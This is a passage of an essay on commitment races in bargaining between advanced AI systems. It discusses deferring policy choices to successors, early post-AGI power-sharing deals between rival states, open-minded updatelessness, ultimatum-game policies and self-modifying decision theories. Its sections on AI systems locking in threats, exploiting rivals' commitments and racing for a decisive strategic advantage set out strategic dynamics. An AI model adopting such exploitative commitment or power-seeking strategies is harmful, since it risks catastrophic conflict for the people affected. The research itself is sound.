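Successors that are much better at avoiding conflict may still leave everyone worse off if the possible loss grows faster than the risk falls. For example, if the risk falls from 5% to 2%, the expected loss is lower when the possible loss doubles but higher when it triples.

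The inequality omits what Alice might gain from a successful commitment. If committing brings her 10 extra units in the 95% of cases without a catastrophe, its expected net loss falls from 50 to 40.5. Deferral then stops being worthwhile once the later loss exceeds about 1,525.

It also favours commitment by assuming that committing now would settle the dispute permanently. Suppose instead that a larger dispute, with 3,000 units to lose, will arise whatever Alice does. If she has locked in a policy with a 5% chance of disaster, and the first dispute doesn't end in catastrophe, she faces the same risk in the second. Her total expected cost is then about 190, compared with 70 for deferring. The postponement objection is therefore strongest when an early commitment would end the matter. Someone who can never revise her policy may face many rivals, and each one brings another chance of a clash.

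Deferral also has to end eventually. If each successor passed the question on at an expected loss of 10, five rounds would bring the total to 50, the same as the expected loss from committing at the start. A plan to defer therefore needs some account of what a successor must learn before it decides.

Nobody has measured any of these quantities for advanced AI. The inequality is useful mainly for identifying where people disagree. Someone who expects successors to understand each other well will choose a low q′, while someone who expects faster races and more destructive weapons will choose a high L′.

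### Why today's developers might find agreement easier

Torges argues that AI developers may be better placed to coordinate than their more far-sighted successors, whether AI systems or humans with AI advice, because developers know less about who would benefit from each arrangement.

Suppose two developers are choosing between two bargaining standards for their systems. One standard will eventually give Alice's side 60 units and Bob's side 40, and the other will do the reverse. If neither developer can tell which is which, each standard has an expected value of 50 units to each side, so they can easily agree on either. If both think there is a 55% chance that the first standard favours Alice, it is worth 51 to her side and the alternative is worth 49. They then disagree over 2 units, while successors that knew which standard favoured Alice would disagree over 20.

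The developers would still be confident that avoiding a catastrophic conflict was very valuable. Their situation would be closer to a pure coordination game, in which choosing the same standard matters much more than which standard it is.

Torges adds two further reasons. The first is that people tend to fear losses more than they value equal gains, and not to care about very large gains in proportion to their size. Both tendencies favour avoiding disaster over holding out for a larger share, and AI systems may be less likely to have them. The second is that people may not know what the best possible deals look like. He cites the political scientist Oran Young, who argued in 1989 that negotiators in this position have more reason to explore and less reason to use hard tactics. They may miss some gains but are less likely to deadlock.

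According to Torges, developers could use this advantage in two ways. They could build separate systems with compatible features, for example by giving the people who train them common instructions on which bargaining behaviour to approve. Or they could build one joint system, leaving no separate systems to fight each other. He prefers the joint system but suspects that developers would find compatible features cheaper. He knew of no case of rivals merging to solve this kind of coordination problem.

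Evidence from human cultures gives some support to the worry about developing AI systems separately. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other can accept the offer or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. Torges cites a 2005 study by Henrich and colleagues in which average offers ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies, while Western university students usually offered between 42% and 48%. Different upbringings can evidently produce different bargaining habits. Torges finds only weak evidence that these differences worsen cooperation between cultures, since distrust of strangers could explain the same results.

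He thinks developers may not agree. If one is clearly ahead, the others may adapt to its choice. In a close race, developers may fix their choices before seeing anyone else's. If they release many versions, each developer may hold out in the hope that the others will adapt first. The AI systems would face the same difficulties, although the developers may be less sure what they stand to gain.

Torges's argument therefore supports an early joint agreement, but it doesn't support a company locking in its own demands alone. Developers' ignorance early on makes it easier for them to choose a standard, but also easier to choose a bad one.

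### Deals that depend on not knowing who will win

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives a different reason to reach some agreements early. Two homeowners can insure each other against lightning only while neither knows whose house it will strike. Rivals may likewise be able to agree to share future power only while neither knows who will come out ahead, so the opportunity will disappear if AI development reveals the winner.

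The paper's main example is a race between the United States and China for a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to take almost all future resources. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Each side values resources logarithmically, with every tenfold increase adding 1 to their value, so 1 unit has a value of 0, 100 units have a value of 2 and 10,000 units have a value of 4. A fifty-fifty gamble between 10,000 units and 1 therefore has an expected value of 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. Both sides would much prefer 5,000 units each to that gamble.

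The surplus is what remains after each side gets just enough to make it willing to give up the race. It shrinks as the odds become more lopsided.

| US chance of winning | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% of resources | 1% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 39.8% | 0.03% | 60.2% |
| 95% | 63.1% | 0.02% | 36.9% |
| 99% | 91.2% | 0.01% | 8.8% |

Both sides would prefer an even split to racing as long as the American chance of winning was between about 8% and 92%.

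Forethought also proves that waiting reduces the surplus on average. If p is the American chance of winning, the surplus is

S(p) = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1−p)).

Suppose p is 50% today and will be either 90% or 10% by next year, with equal probability. In either case, the surplus falls from 9,800 units to about 6,016. More generally, if the parties update their beliefs rationally, today's estimate of p equals the average of their possible future estimates. Because the surplus is a concave function of p, changes in the estimate reduce the surplus on average, even though a move towards even odds increases it. The leading side may still want to hold out for better terms, but the weaker side can offer it a larger share to settle now.

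The result depends on the parties being risk-averse. If each side valued every extra unit equally, the guaranteed amounts needed to satisfy them would total 10,001 units, one more than the winner could control. That would leave no surplus to share, unless the race itself destroyed something. Since Torges expects AI systems to respond to scale more than people do, human leaders may have more to gain from such a deal than their successors would.

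Early uncertainty could also produce fairer terms. Forethought compares it to the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose a society's rules without knowing their own place in it. They have a reason to choose rules that work well for everyone, whereas people who know they are strong can push for rules that favor themselves. The comparison is imperfect because states already know a good deal about their own position.

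But even under uncertainty, the two powers must still agree on a split. At even odds, they would accept any split that gave each at least 1%, so they have more possible deals to disagree about than they would later. Equal odds make an equal split a natural choice, but each side could still lock in a demand for 60%. An early deal therefore requires them to negotiate before committing, which the pressure of a commitment race makes harder.

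Enforcement may be harder still. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a shorter version of the paper, objected that powerful parties have often broken their agreements once they could. The paper suggests that the two powers could grow in step, so that neither could win through a single betrayal. They could also build AI systems that punish violations proportionately, or a joint force that enforces the terms. The paper's assessment of these methods is more hopeful than not, though it notes that they would be untested. They also require very strong commitment devices, which could do great harm if they bound a party to a badly chosen policy.

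### Guardrails for early deals

Forethought accepts that people may agree to terms before they are wise enough to judge them. It distinguishes regretting the loss of a reasonable bet from discovering that the bet was never reasonable. In the 1990s, for example, the Russian government gave citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most people sold them almost immediately for trivial sums, and insiders who understood their value became extremely rich.

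The paper proposes several guardrails:

- Only parties that can show they understand a deal could enter it.
- An impartial body could void a deal if a party had seriously misjudged the terms, given what it could have known at the time.
- The parties could agree in advance that a future AI model may cancel a poorly conceived deal.
- A cap could limit how much anyone commits, for example to 10% of their eventual claim on future resources.
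- Separate rules could forbid harmful uses of the resources, such as building weapons.

An escape clause would be hard to design for a deal between two great powers. Whichever won the race would have a strong incentive to call the original agreement a mistake, so the clause would need a judge that the winner could not control.

A cap looks more promising, although the paper discusses it mainly for individuals. In the example of the two powers, suppose each promises to give the other 10% of whatever it wins. The winner keeps about 9,000 units and the loser gets about 1,000. Given the paper's assumptions about what each side values, this deal is worth as much to each side beforehand as a guaranteed 3,000 units, compared with 100 for the race without a deal and 5,000 for an even split. A modest early promise could therefore provide much of the benefit and leave most of the resources for a later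 decision, but the winner would make that decision from a position of great strength.

Time limits are another way to leave room for later judgement. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. Forethought thinks this may have made the treaty possible. But if two powers know a deal will soon expire, they may race for the stronger position in the next negotiation, and the deal may collapse early.

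### Agreeing on principles now and terms later

*Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026) summarised the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. In response, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested taking the paper's escape clauses further. If the parties trust a future decision-maker to cancel a bad deal, they might also trust it to work out the terms. They could agree now on general principles of exchange and leave wiser successors to interpret them fairly. He accepted that some useful deals may be possible only if made early, but he expected wise early deals to look quite different from the paper's examples.

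Cotton-Barratt's proposal combines an early agreement with deferral. The parties commit while neither knows who will be strong, but they don't need to foresee every dispute, which would be especially hard before the transition to advanced AI. GovAI's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, a report on legal tools for that transition, observes that the prospect of radical change gives people a reason to make agreements beforehand but also makes those agreements harder to write.

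Economic theory offers some support for leaving terms vague. AEI's *Will AI Agents Make the Perfect Contract* describes a result by Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, who compare the cost of writing a precise contract with the cost of proving a breach afterwards. They find that tiny writing costs can make an incomplete contract the best choice, even when the stakes are high. But companies can take a dispute over a vague contract to court, and two great powers would first have to create an equivalent.

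Another commenter, OscarD, proposed that the United States and China build one superintelligent system together. The two countries would agree on some core moral principles or on a process of moral reflection, and the system would work out the rest. Each side might accept because it believes its own values are right and expects fair reflection to confirm them. A joint system would also help with enforcement. Michael Dickens replied that if the two countries could cooperate this closely, he would rather they agreed not to build superintelligence until there was broad consensus on how to do it safely.

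Agreeing on a principle can also hide a disagreement about what it means. If Alice and Bob agree only that the division should be fair, Alice's successor may take this to mean the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and Bob's the Nash solution. Their demands could then clash just as they would have without the agreement. Alice and Bob would do better to agree on an interpreter when they agree on the principle, while neither can tell whom that interpreter would favour.

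## Can an agent defer without being exploited by one that commits first?

Suppose Alice announces that she will let a successor choose her bargaining policy. Bob can then commit to demanding 70 of the 100 units before the successor takes over. The successor can accept the remaining 30 or start a fight that leaves it with minus 50. The better it is at judging consequences, the more reliably it will accept 30, so the wisdom Alice was waiting for could make her side easier to exploit.

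Bob's plan works only if the successor learns of his commitment and then gives way. Alice can try to prevent either.

### Refusing to hear about the rival's commitment

In DiGiovanni's two-phase model, an agent can block itself from learning what the other has committed to. Suppose Alice wants to use a policy of splitting evenly with anyone who asks for 50, but can't yet make it credible. Bob might commit to demanding 70 in the meantime, but he would want to do so only if he expected it to influence her. She tries to show him that it can't by blocking herself from learning what he has committed to until she can credibly commit to her own policy.

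Committing first gains Bob nothing if Alice can't see the commitment. If she is listening, committing to 70 gets him 70. But if she is not listening and later binds herself to accept no less than 50, the same commitment leads to a fight and he ends up with minus 50, when he could have had 50 by asking for 50.

Bob has to believe that she isn't listening, but he doesn't have to be certain. If L is the chance that she is secretly listening, committing to 70 is better for him than asking for 50 when

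70L − 50(1 − L) > 50,

which means L has to be above five sixths. If a fight would cost him 950 instead of 50, L has to be above 98%. Even moderately good evidence that Alice has closed the channel could therefore deter him.

However, she may find it hard to stay ignorant. A server that both sides trust could confirm that she has received no messages, but she can also learn about Bob by thinking about him. If she models him well enough to work out that he has committed to 70, blocking messages hasn't helped. She would also have to limit how closely she models him while choosing a policy for dealing with him.

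DiGiovanni warns that this defence is risky because Bob might do the same. If both close their channels, neither can influence the other. They are back in the simultaneous game, where each settles on a policy without seeing the other's, and they fight if the policies are incompatible. This can happen even if neither is greedy, because they may sincerely disagree about what is fair.

Closing the channel deters only a rival who commits in order to influence Alice. If Bob commits for some other reason, or did so before she stopped listening, she loses the chance to take 30 instead of fighting.

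### Open-minded updatelessness

Alice could instead listen to Bob but refuse to concede just because he has committed. An updateless agent can do this because it follows the plan that looked best to it earlier. But it may have known too little then to choose well.

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) proposes a way to correct this. It distinguishes uncertainty about a possibility, where the agent gives it some probability, from unawareness, where the agent has never thought of it.

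When an open-minded agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it takes these steps:

1. It adds the new possibility to the ones it already knew about.
2. It asks what probability it should have given each of them at the outset, judging by what it understands now. These starting probabilities are its revised prior.
3. It works out which plan would have been best under that prior, considering only plans that fit what it has already done.
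4. It follows that plan from then on.

Macé and colleagues illustrate this with a game of Chicken. Alice gets 0 if she dares and her opponent swerves, −1 if she swerves and he dares, and −10 if they crash. Her opponent moves first, but he can predict her perfectly. A normal opponent chooses his best reply to her plan, so he swerves if she plans to dare no matter what he does. At first Alice knows only about normal opponents, so she plans always to dare and expects to get 0.

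Alice then sees her opponent dare, and it occurs to her that some opponents might dare no matter what. Macé and colleagues call such an opponent crazy, but note that in a more realistic bargain he might have committed because of a fairness principle she had not considered.

Let c be the probability she now thinks she should have assigned, at the outset, to facing a crazy opponent. If she always dares, she gets 0 against normal opponents and −10 against crazy ones, or −10c on average. If she plans to swerve whenever her opponent dares, she gets −1 against both, because a normal opponent foresees this and dares too. The second plan is therefore better if c is above 10%.

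If she thinks she should have given both types equal probability, always daring would have averaged −5, so she swerves. A closed-minded agent would stick to its original plan as if it had never thought of crazy opponents, and would crash.

Now suppose c is only 5%. Always daring then averages −0.5, so Alice dares and crashes. She can see the crash coming, because a normal opponent would have swerved. An agent that acted on this evidence would swerve, but Alice keeps daring because her plan would have made normal opponents swerve, and they were 95% of the opponents she might have met. An open-minded agent revises its starting probabilities but still doesn't let an opponent's move change its plan in the ordinary way, which makes it harder to exploit than an agent that simply adapts.

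### The price of an open mind

When c is above 10%, a normal opponent can exploit Alice. He dares so that she will think of crazy opponents and swerve. She then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded agent would have got 0.

Macé and colleagues accept this. If c is 50%, being open-minded gets Alice 1 less against a normal opponent and 9 more against a crazy one. They also consider an agent that is open-minded except when that would let someone exploit it. In this game that agent always dares, so it crashes into every crazy opponent. They show that an agent can't always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the best plan under its revised prior, and they would choose to follow the plan.

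The argument is convincing if Alice has chosen c well, but the proposal includes no method for choosing it. She could give every type of opponent equal probability, favour simpler hypotheses, or think about the processes that might have produced her opponents. Reverse Bayesianism keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities the same when a new one is added. It doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get, and whether Alice yields depends on that. Some philosophers also reject it as a general rule, because a new possibility can change how plausible the old ones look relative to each other.

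How easily Alice can be exploited depends heavily on her prior over opponent types. If she gives equal probability to every type she can think of, a type she has just thought of will often start with a probability well above 10%. Bob could then get his way by acting like a type she had never imagined. A more sceptical prior would protect her from this trick but lead to more crashes with opponents who really can't back down.

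### Does the power to revise a commitment weaken it?

One critic objected that any mechanism for changing a commitment gives up value in a game like Chicken, because a player who can reconsider may lose to an opponent who commits in the meantime.

Macé and colleagues accept that Alice loses to some exploiters, but argue that she loses nothing when judged by what she would have wanted to commit to from the start, had she been aware of everything she is aware of now. They consider this the standard that matters, and by acting on it she in effect defers to a better-informed version of herself.

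The critic also suggested that Alice could allow for her ignorance from the start by being somewhat conservative. The proposal's defenders agreed that she should reserve some probability for possibilities she hasn't thought of, and that this could prevent some bad commitments. But once she discovers a specific possibility, she still has to decide whether to judge her plan by her old prior or a better one.

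Kokotajlo raised a more serious difficulty. If surprising behaviour can change Alice's prior, her rivals have a reason to behave surprisingly, and they may race to commit to strange strategies before she does. The reply was that rivals can gain only by making her aware of things she would have wanted to know anyway. If she had known about crazy opponents from the start, she would have planned to swerve, and normal opponents would have exploited that too.

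This reply shows that an open-minded agent is no easier to exploit than one that knew everything from the start, but not that the race to commit first would end. If Alice believes that enough of her rivals are immovable, each rival still gains by looking immovable.

Macé and colleagues also acknowledge that an open-minded agent might want to become closed-minded. Staying open-minded may take too much computation, or the agent may fear acquiring beliefs or preferences it doesn't currently endorse. Others might find a fixed policy easier to predict, which would make it a more effective commitment. This last reason also drives commitment races, so Alice can't assume her successors will stay open-minded just because she did.

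Few people have tested these arguments. LessWrong's reference entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited in May 2026, lists only three posts on the subject.

### Deferring to a maximally wise self

Agents can be wrong in ways that have nothing to do with overlooked possibilities. In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, a 2024 essay by the AI researcher Abram Demski, one of the original proposal's authors explained that an agent could also revise its prior after reflecting on how to set one. (UDT stands for updateless decision theory.)

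DiGiovanni, who credits the idea to Clifton, would go further and allow any refinement that a maximally wise version of the agent would endorse. He calls this "really open-minded updatelessness". Alice would commit to doing whatever that wiser version of her, judging from the moment she went updateless, would have wanted. In principle, this could protect her from exploitation without tying her to the naive philosophical assumptions she started with.

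But she has to define "maximally wise", and a bad definition could itself become locked in. DiGiovanni imagines an AI system that defines it as having the system's latest list of possibilities, principles for setting priors, and view of what the world is made of, all of which can improve over time. Later, the system stops fully accepting Bayesian epistemology, which represents beliefs as probabilities, and no longer thinks in terms of priors. But its definition of wisdom still requires a prior, so the system has accidentally locked itself into Bayesianism.

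In the Chicken example, suppose Alice comes to believe that any value of c from 5% to 50% is reasonable and that no single value is justified. Daring is the better plan at 5%, and swerving is better at 50%. If her definition of wisdom requires one prior, she has to pick a value, and whether she crashes depends on that arbitrary choice.

A looser definition is also risky. If Alice counts herself as wiser whenever an argument persuades her, Bob can try to win by supplying persuasive arguments. Her definition needs to separate real progress from manipulation, and nobody has yet worked out how to do that. DiGiovanni suggests looking for a definition that would be good enough to lock in, given the downsides of refining it further, but acknowledges it is unclear how to tell when a definition is good enough.

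### Yudkowsky's policy for the ultimatum game

An open-minded agent can also adopt better bargaining policies as it learns of them. One candidate is Yudkowsky's policy for the ultimatum game, a form of the Fair Policy, which refuses unfair offers some of the time. The reference article *Ultimatum Game* describes it for a game with 10 units to divide.

Under both causal and evidential decision theory, a responder offered 1 unit should take it, because 1 is better than nothing. A proposer who knows this will offer only 1, so the responder's flexibility leaves it with almost nothing.

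Suppose Alice is the responder and thinks 5 is fair. For an offer q below 5, *Ultimatum Game* suggests that she accept with probability

p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01.

Without the exponent, Bob would average exactly 5 whatever he offered. The exponent makes his average fall slightly as his offer gets worse. If he offers 2, for example, Alice accepts with a probability just under 5/8, which leaves him 8 units, so he averages just under 5. The last column shows how often people accepted each offer in one set of experiments.

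| Offer to Alice | Chance that she accepts | Bob's average | Alice's average | Acceptance rate among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5.000 | 5.00 | 96% |
| 4 | 83% | 4.991 | 3.33 | 79% |
| 3 | 71% | 4.983 | 2.14 | 45% |
| 2 | 62% | 4.977 | 1.24 | 27% |
| 1 | 55% | 4.971 | 0.55 | 20% |

Now suppose Alice had never heard of this policy and, worried about needless conflict, committed to accept anything above 20%. Bob can offer her slightly more than 2 and keep almost 8. If she later learns of the policy, which would have given Bob no reason to make such an offer, she can switch to it only if she is open-minded. Otherwise she will keep accepting offers like his.

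Yudkowsky's policy also has drawbacks. If Bob still offers 2, both get nothing 38% of the time. Yudkowsky accepted some waste because Stuart Armstrong, another researcher, had proved that no bargaining solution can both avoid waste and give the parties no reason to lie about their preferences. Nobody has derived the policy from a formal decision theory.

Under the formula, Bob also loses little by making a low offer. If he offers Alice 3 instead of 5, he loses less than 0.02 units on average. If just 1% of responders accept anything and he can't tell who they are, offering 3 earns him slightly more than offering 5. *Ultimatum Game* suggests that this may be why people refuse low offers so often. When most responders accept an offer of 3 only 70% of the time, offering 3 earns Bob more than offering 5 only if more than 1 in 14 responders are softer and accept it 90% of the time. So if some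 agents are known to yield, the others may have to risk more conflict to protect themselves.

Deferral creates a further problem because the policy depends on a number for the fair share. Suppose Alice commits to the policy now but leaves that number to her successor, and Bob thinks the successor is equally likely to choose 4 or 6. His best offer is 4, which the successor accepts if it chooses 4 and accepts about two thirds of the time if it chooses 6. Bob averages about 5 and Alice's side about 3.3, with the rest lost to refusals. By leaving the number open, Alice has encouraged Bob to offer the lowest share that her successor might consider fair. She would do better if her successor settled the number before Bob made his offer.

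The article applies similar reasoning to a proposer who faces a robot that refuses anything below 9. If someone designed the robot to behave this way, the proposer should offer 9 at most 55% of the time. If it offered 9 more often, other agents would gain by turning themselves into such robots. But a farmer shouldn't reject a field because it produces an "unfair" amount of grain, since nobody designed the field to exploit farmers. An agent using this policy therefore has to judge why its counterpart is inflexible, which may be difficult if the counterpart became inflexible without intending to exploit anyone.

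### How much can updatelessness solve?

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updatelessness, argues that it will not solve most problems of this kind.

Soto thinks every agent faces a trade-off. If Alice lets her choice depend on what Bob does, she can avoid a fight when he has really committed, but he can exploit this. Ignoring what he does protects her from exploitation, but she may then fight when she should have yielded. Learning everything first and then deciding which information to use doesn't remove the trade-off. Bob can influence that decision if it depends on what she has learned, and if it doesn't, she has gained nothing by learning.

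She therefore has to decide in advance what to respond to, based on her starting beliefs. Another agent with different starting beliefs may decide differently, and their policies may clash. Soto thinks open-minded updatelessness doesn't remove this trade-off but may help identify partial commitments that are likely to do more good than harm.

Yudkowsky replied that he didn't see updatelessness as a refusal to learn or a fear of information. An updateless agent responds to new information as its past self would have wanted, so learning shouldn't harm it unless another agent specifically punishes it for having learned something. Yudkowsky thinks the punishing agent would lose by doing so.

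Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn, but he worried that an agent has to choose beforehand how its actions will depend on what it learns, and can choose badly. He knew of no convincing argument that most superintelligent systems would end up with compatible beliefs or ideas of fairness. Greater intelligence might not help enough, because the difficulty grows with the players' abilities, just as a better Go player finds it easier to beat a human but no easier to beat a copy of itself.

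Another participant suggested that Alice could resist a committed rival just enough to make him wish he had cooperated, much as in the ultimatum policy. Soto shared the intuition but asked why Bob wouldn't go further and punish any idea of fairness too different from his own. He thought it less likely than not that superintelligent systems would easily avoid commitment races. His argument shows that updatelessness can't guarantee coordination, but it doesn't show how often coordination would fail. Soto says the problem might turn out to be small in practice.

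In his essay, Demski defends open-minded updatelessness by arguing that strict updatelessness requires too much of an agent's starting beliefs. He imagines that Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000 if it predicted that you would pay after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays.

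But suppose Omega returns every week with the same offer, based on the same toss. The updateless agent pays $100 every week forever for the sake of a world where the coin landed heads. Demski expects that many readers would feel foolish about paying by the hundredth week.

The agent's starting beliefs may also include much stranger worlds. If it initially assigned a 50% probability to being in a world run by lizards who richly reward agents that don't reason updatelessly, it might refuse to pay Omega on Earth to earn the lizards' reward in their world. It would keep refusing no matter how much evidence it had that it lived on Earth. Demski concludes that a reason based on an agent's prior is not necessarily a good reason.

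An imagined critic in Demski's essay replies that an agent has no choice but to trust its own prior. In response, Demski asks us to imagine that we built an AI system with exactly the right values and wanted it to use humanity's prior, but had only narrowed that prior down to two candidates, one of which would lead to catastrophe. We would want the system to find out which was correct and stop giving weight to the other. He argues that people are in a similar position because they are still working out which prior they should use.

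An updateless agent could learn by updating on each piece of evidence after a delay. It would pay Omega for a while and then stop. Demski doesn't claim that every rational agent must do this, and in bargaining an opponent can exploit it. If Bob knows that Alice will eventually treat his commitment to 70 as a settled fact, he can commit and wait until she does. The delay protects her only if he would lose more by waiting than he would gain.

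Demski's imagined critic also argues that an agent which updates at all has a reason to make itself more updateless. Demski replied in 2024 that he knew of no theorem showing that an updateless agent would choose to keep its own design. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) have since sketched basic results of this kind for several versions of updateless decision theory. Relying on an open-minded successor would require similar results for open-minded agents, because a successor that can rewrite itself might make itself less open-minded just before an important bargain.

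## Would the successors be wiser about bargaining?

An agent that defers its choice of bargaining policy is relying on its successors to choose better. A good policy depends partly on questions whose answers nobody can check, and a successor could be far more capable than its predecessor without being any better at answering them. The rapid improvement of AI systems at many tasks therefore doesn't guarantee that successors will choose better policies.

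### What "wiser" has to mean

Suppose Alice's successor has to decide whether to bind itself to a demand for 60 of the 100 units. It may know more than Alice did, for example about how Bob's systems have bargained. It may also reason better about questions with checkable answers, such as whether two conditional commitments, written as programs, would lead to a deal or a fight when both are run. And it may have better judgement on questions that no proof or experiment can settle, such as whether the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is fairer, or how much probability to give a type of opponent that nobody has met.

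Developers can train a system on problems with known answers and measure its progress, so its knowledge and checkable reasoning will probably improve, but they have no known answers against which to train or measure its judgement.

Research on human wisdom makes a similar distinction. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, describe wisdom as a set of strategies for intractable problems, which analytic techniques cannot solve. A problem can be intractable because it involves values that can't be measured on one scale, because nobody can list the possible outcomes or give them probabilities, because the situation is far outside anyone's experience, or because finding the best answer would take too much computation. A first bargain between two very powerful AI systems could be intractable for all of these reasons.

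People handle such problems partly with rules of thumb, which often conflict. Johnson and colleagues mention "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost", which could be the arguments for waiting and for committing early in a commitment race. Choosing between such rules takes other skills, such as recognising the limits of one's knowledge, seeking out other viewpoints and balancing different people's interests. Language models can monitor their own thinking to some extent, and can sort maths problems by the method needed to solve them. But they often invent an answer instead of admitting ignorance, and they misjudge the strength of their evidence. That assessment dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

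A successor with these skills would be slower to make a commitment it did not understand, which would be a considerable benefit. But two humble, open-minded systems can still reach opposite views about what is fair.

### Concepts that define a catastrophic mistake

Many people in AI safety like the idea of making AI systems wiser before they do anything irreversible in unfamiliar territory. In 2025, DiGiovanni asked what kind of wisdom this would require. His answer was a clearer view of what it means for a decision to be a catastrophic mistake. He calls something a wisdom concept if it meets two conditions:

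1. People's views on it help determine what counts as a catastrophic mistake.
2. Nobody can clearly verify that one view of it is more correct than another.

In the earlier example of committing to 60, where a clash would leave each side with −950, committing is worthwhile only if the other side's chance of committing is below 1%. Suppose Alice's successor knows two methods of forming beliefs about unfamiliar opponents. One gives a chance of 0.5%, so committing gains 5 units on average. The other gives 2%, so committing loses 10 on average. Both methods have done equally well on every forecast that anyone could check. The successor therefore can't tell from its track record which method is right for a case like this, or whether committing would be a sensible risk or a reckless mistake.

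More evidence about Bob might help, but the successor may have strategic reasons to ignore it.

DiGiovanni's list of wisdom concepts also covers what makes a decision rational, how to allow for possibilities one has not thought of, how an agent with limited computing power should reason, and what to do when unsure about any of these. Some of these concepts affect even cooperative tools such as conditional commitments, which often depend on what another agent would have done in circumstances that never arose. If Alice can't determine this from Bob's program, she has to interpret his behaviour, and Bob may think a different interpretation is correct. She might then refuse an arrangement that would have helped them both.

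If people leave all these concepts for AI systems to work out, the first systems to do so will already have some attitude towards them. They will use that attitude to judge arguments, and it will shape the successors they build. DiGiovanni concludes that these first systems need sound starting attitudes.

Intent alignment might supply such attitudes by definition, but developers can't observe alignment directly. They can see that a system has not tried to take power and that it performs well on questions with checkable answers, but they don't know whether this good behaviour extends to other questions. DiGiovanni warns that if it does not, leaving everything to the system could be "garbage in, garbage out".

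DiGiovanni judges starting attitudes by what people would endorse after reflection, so a starting attitude is bad if it leads to decisions they would then reject. Without this standard, his argument might seem to undermine itself, because it is unclear how a starting attitude could be sound or unsound if nobody can verify any view of a wisdom concept. The standard is less helpful to people who expect their reflection to end almost anywhere, depending on where it began. They still have a practical reason to care about starting attitudes, because a war is just as destructive whether or not anyone can prove the reasoning behind it wrong.

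### A conversation between two copies

DiGiovanni illustrates the problem with a dialogue between two copies of an imaginary system called AlignedBot. The system has mastered every field with objective feedback, and it has made the world safe from existential threats, so it has no need to hurry. The copies are considering acausal trade, in which parties who can't communicate cooperate by predicting one another.

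One copy proposes doing whatever best serves their values, according to the most reasonable decision theory and probabilities. When asked what this means, it suggests having some copies of themselves reflect on the matter. But the two of them are already doing this, because the humans left the question to them.

The two copies try to estimate how likely it is that certain distant superintelligences make decisions as they do. One settles on 0.213 and defends the principles behind this number by citing its excellent forecasting record. The other asks why success in other settings is a reason to trust the same principles in this very different one. The first can only reply with a further principle, which needs its own defence. They eventually decide to consult their developers' recorded views and idealise them, but then one copy asks what "idealise" means.

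DiGiovanni calls the story a caricature. The story shows that neither time nor general ability guarantees an answer, but it doesn't show that the copies would decide badly. Every chain of justification ends somewhere, for humans as well as machines, and people often make good decisions without defending their first principles. The copies could also decide not to trade until they understood more, though a system facing a rival that is about to commit may not have that choice.

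### Would a system correct its own decision theory?

The Center on Long-Term Risk, citing Cooper and co-authors, treats attitudes to decision theory as not self-correcting, although one might expect an intelligent system to notice a bad decision theory and replace it. Its agenda contains no argument for this, but older work on causal decision theory shows how such an attitude could survive reflection.

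Suppose a system that follows the causal theory expects someone to copy it tomorrow and have the two copies play a Prisoner's Dilemma. If it rewrites itself today to cooperate with copies, the change will cause both of them to cooperate, so the theory recommends the rewrite. But if the copy already exists, the rewrite would change only the original system's move, so the theory recommends against it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) objects that this overlooks the logical connection between identical copies, since if one rewrites itself, so will the other.

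A causal agent that can rewrite itself therefore moves away from causal decision theory (CDT), but does not go as far as the theories that CDT's critics favour. According to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, it will choose to judge all its later actions by a causal analysis fixed at the moment of the rewrite. Critics call the result "son-of-CDT". The rewritten agent takes account of copies made after the rewrite but treats older copies as unrelated to itself.

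An invented example shows how this could hurt an agent in a bargain. On Monday, Bob obtains a copy of Alice's code. On Tuesday, Alice has a chance to rewrite herself, and on Wednesday, Bob decides whether to threaten her. If he does, she would lose 20 units by paying him and 50 by refusing. Before deciding, Bob runs the copy and gives it the same chance to rewrite itself. He threatens Alice only if the copy would pay.

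On Tuesday, Alice reasons that nothing she does can affect a copy that Bob already has. If a threat comes, paying will cost less than refusing, so she stays willing to pay. The copy reasons the same way, so Bob sees that a threat would work and makes one, and Alice loses 20. An agent that treated its choice and the copy's as one decision would have rewritten itself to refuse, and Bob would have left it alone. Alice can't learn from the loss, because by her own theory she made the best choice available. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* includes a blackmail problem of this kind.

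Yudkowsky argued in 2018 that a rival could take almost everything from a causal agent by refusing any split of $10 that gave the rival less than $9.99. The causal agent would treat this refusal as fixed, so it would build successors that accept one cent. A sceptic in the same exchange doubted that the rival could tell which agents descended from a causal one, since a new system might draw on many predecessors. Others have added that a system could hide its origins. The sceptic also argued that the first powerful system could prevent rivals from appearing, which would make its decision theory much less important. Yudkowsky thought that a causal agent might be acceptable for a first, limited task if it could not freely modify itself.

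Philosophers disagree about whether the causal theory needs correcting. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) argues that the right theory should endorse its own use, and that a theory fails this test if it tells agents to replace it as soon as possible. It acknowledges that some causal theorists, including Burgess and Joyce, see nothing irrational in such inconsistency over time. Each side rejects the other's standard for judging theories, so an AI system would have to choose a standard before choosing a theory.

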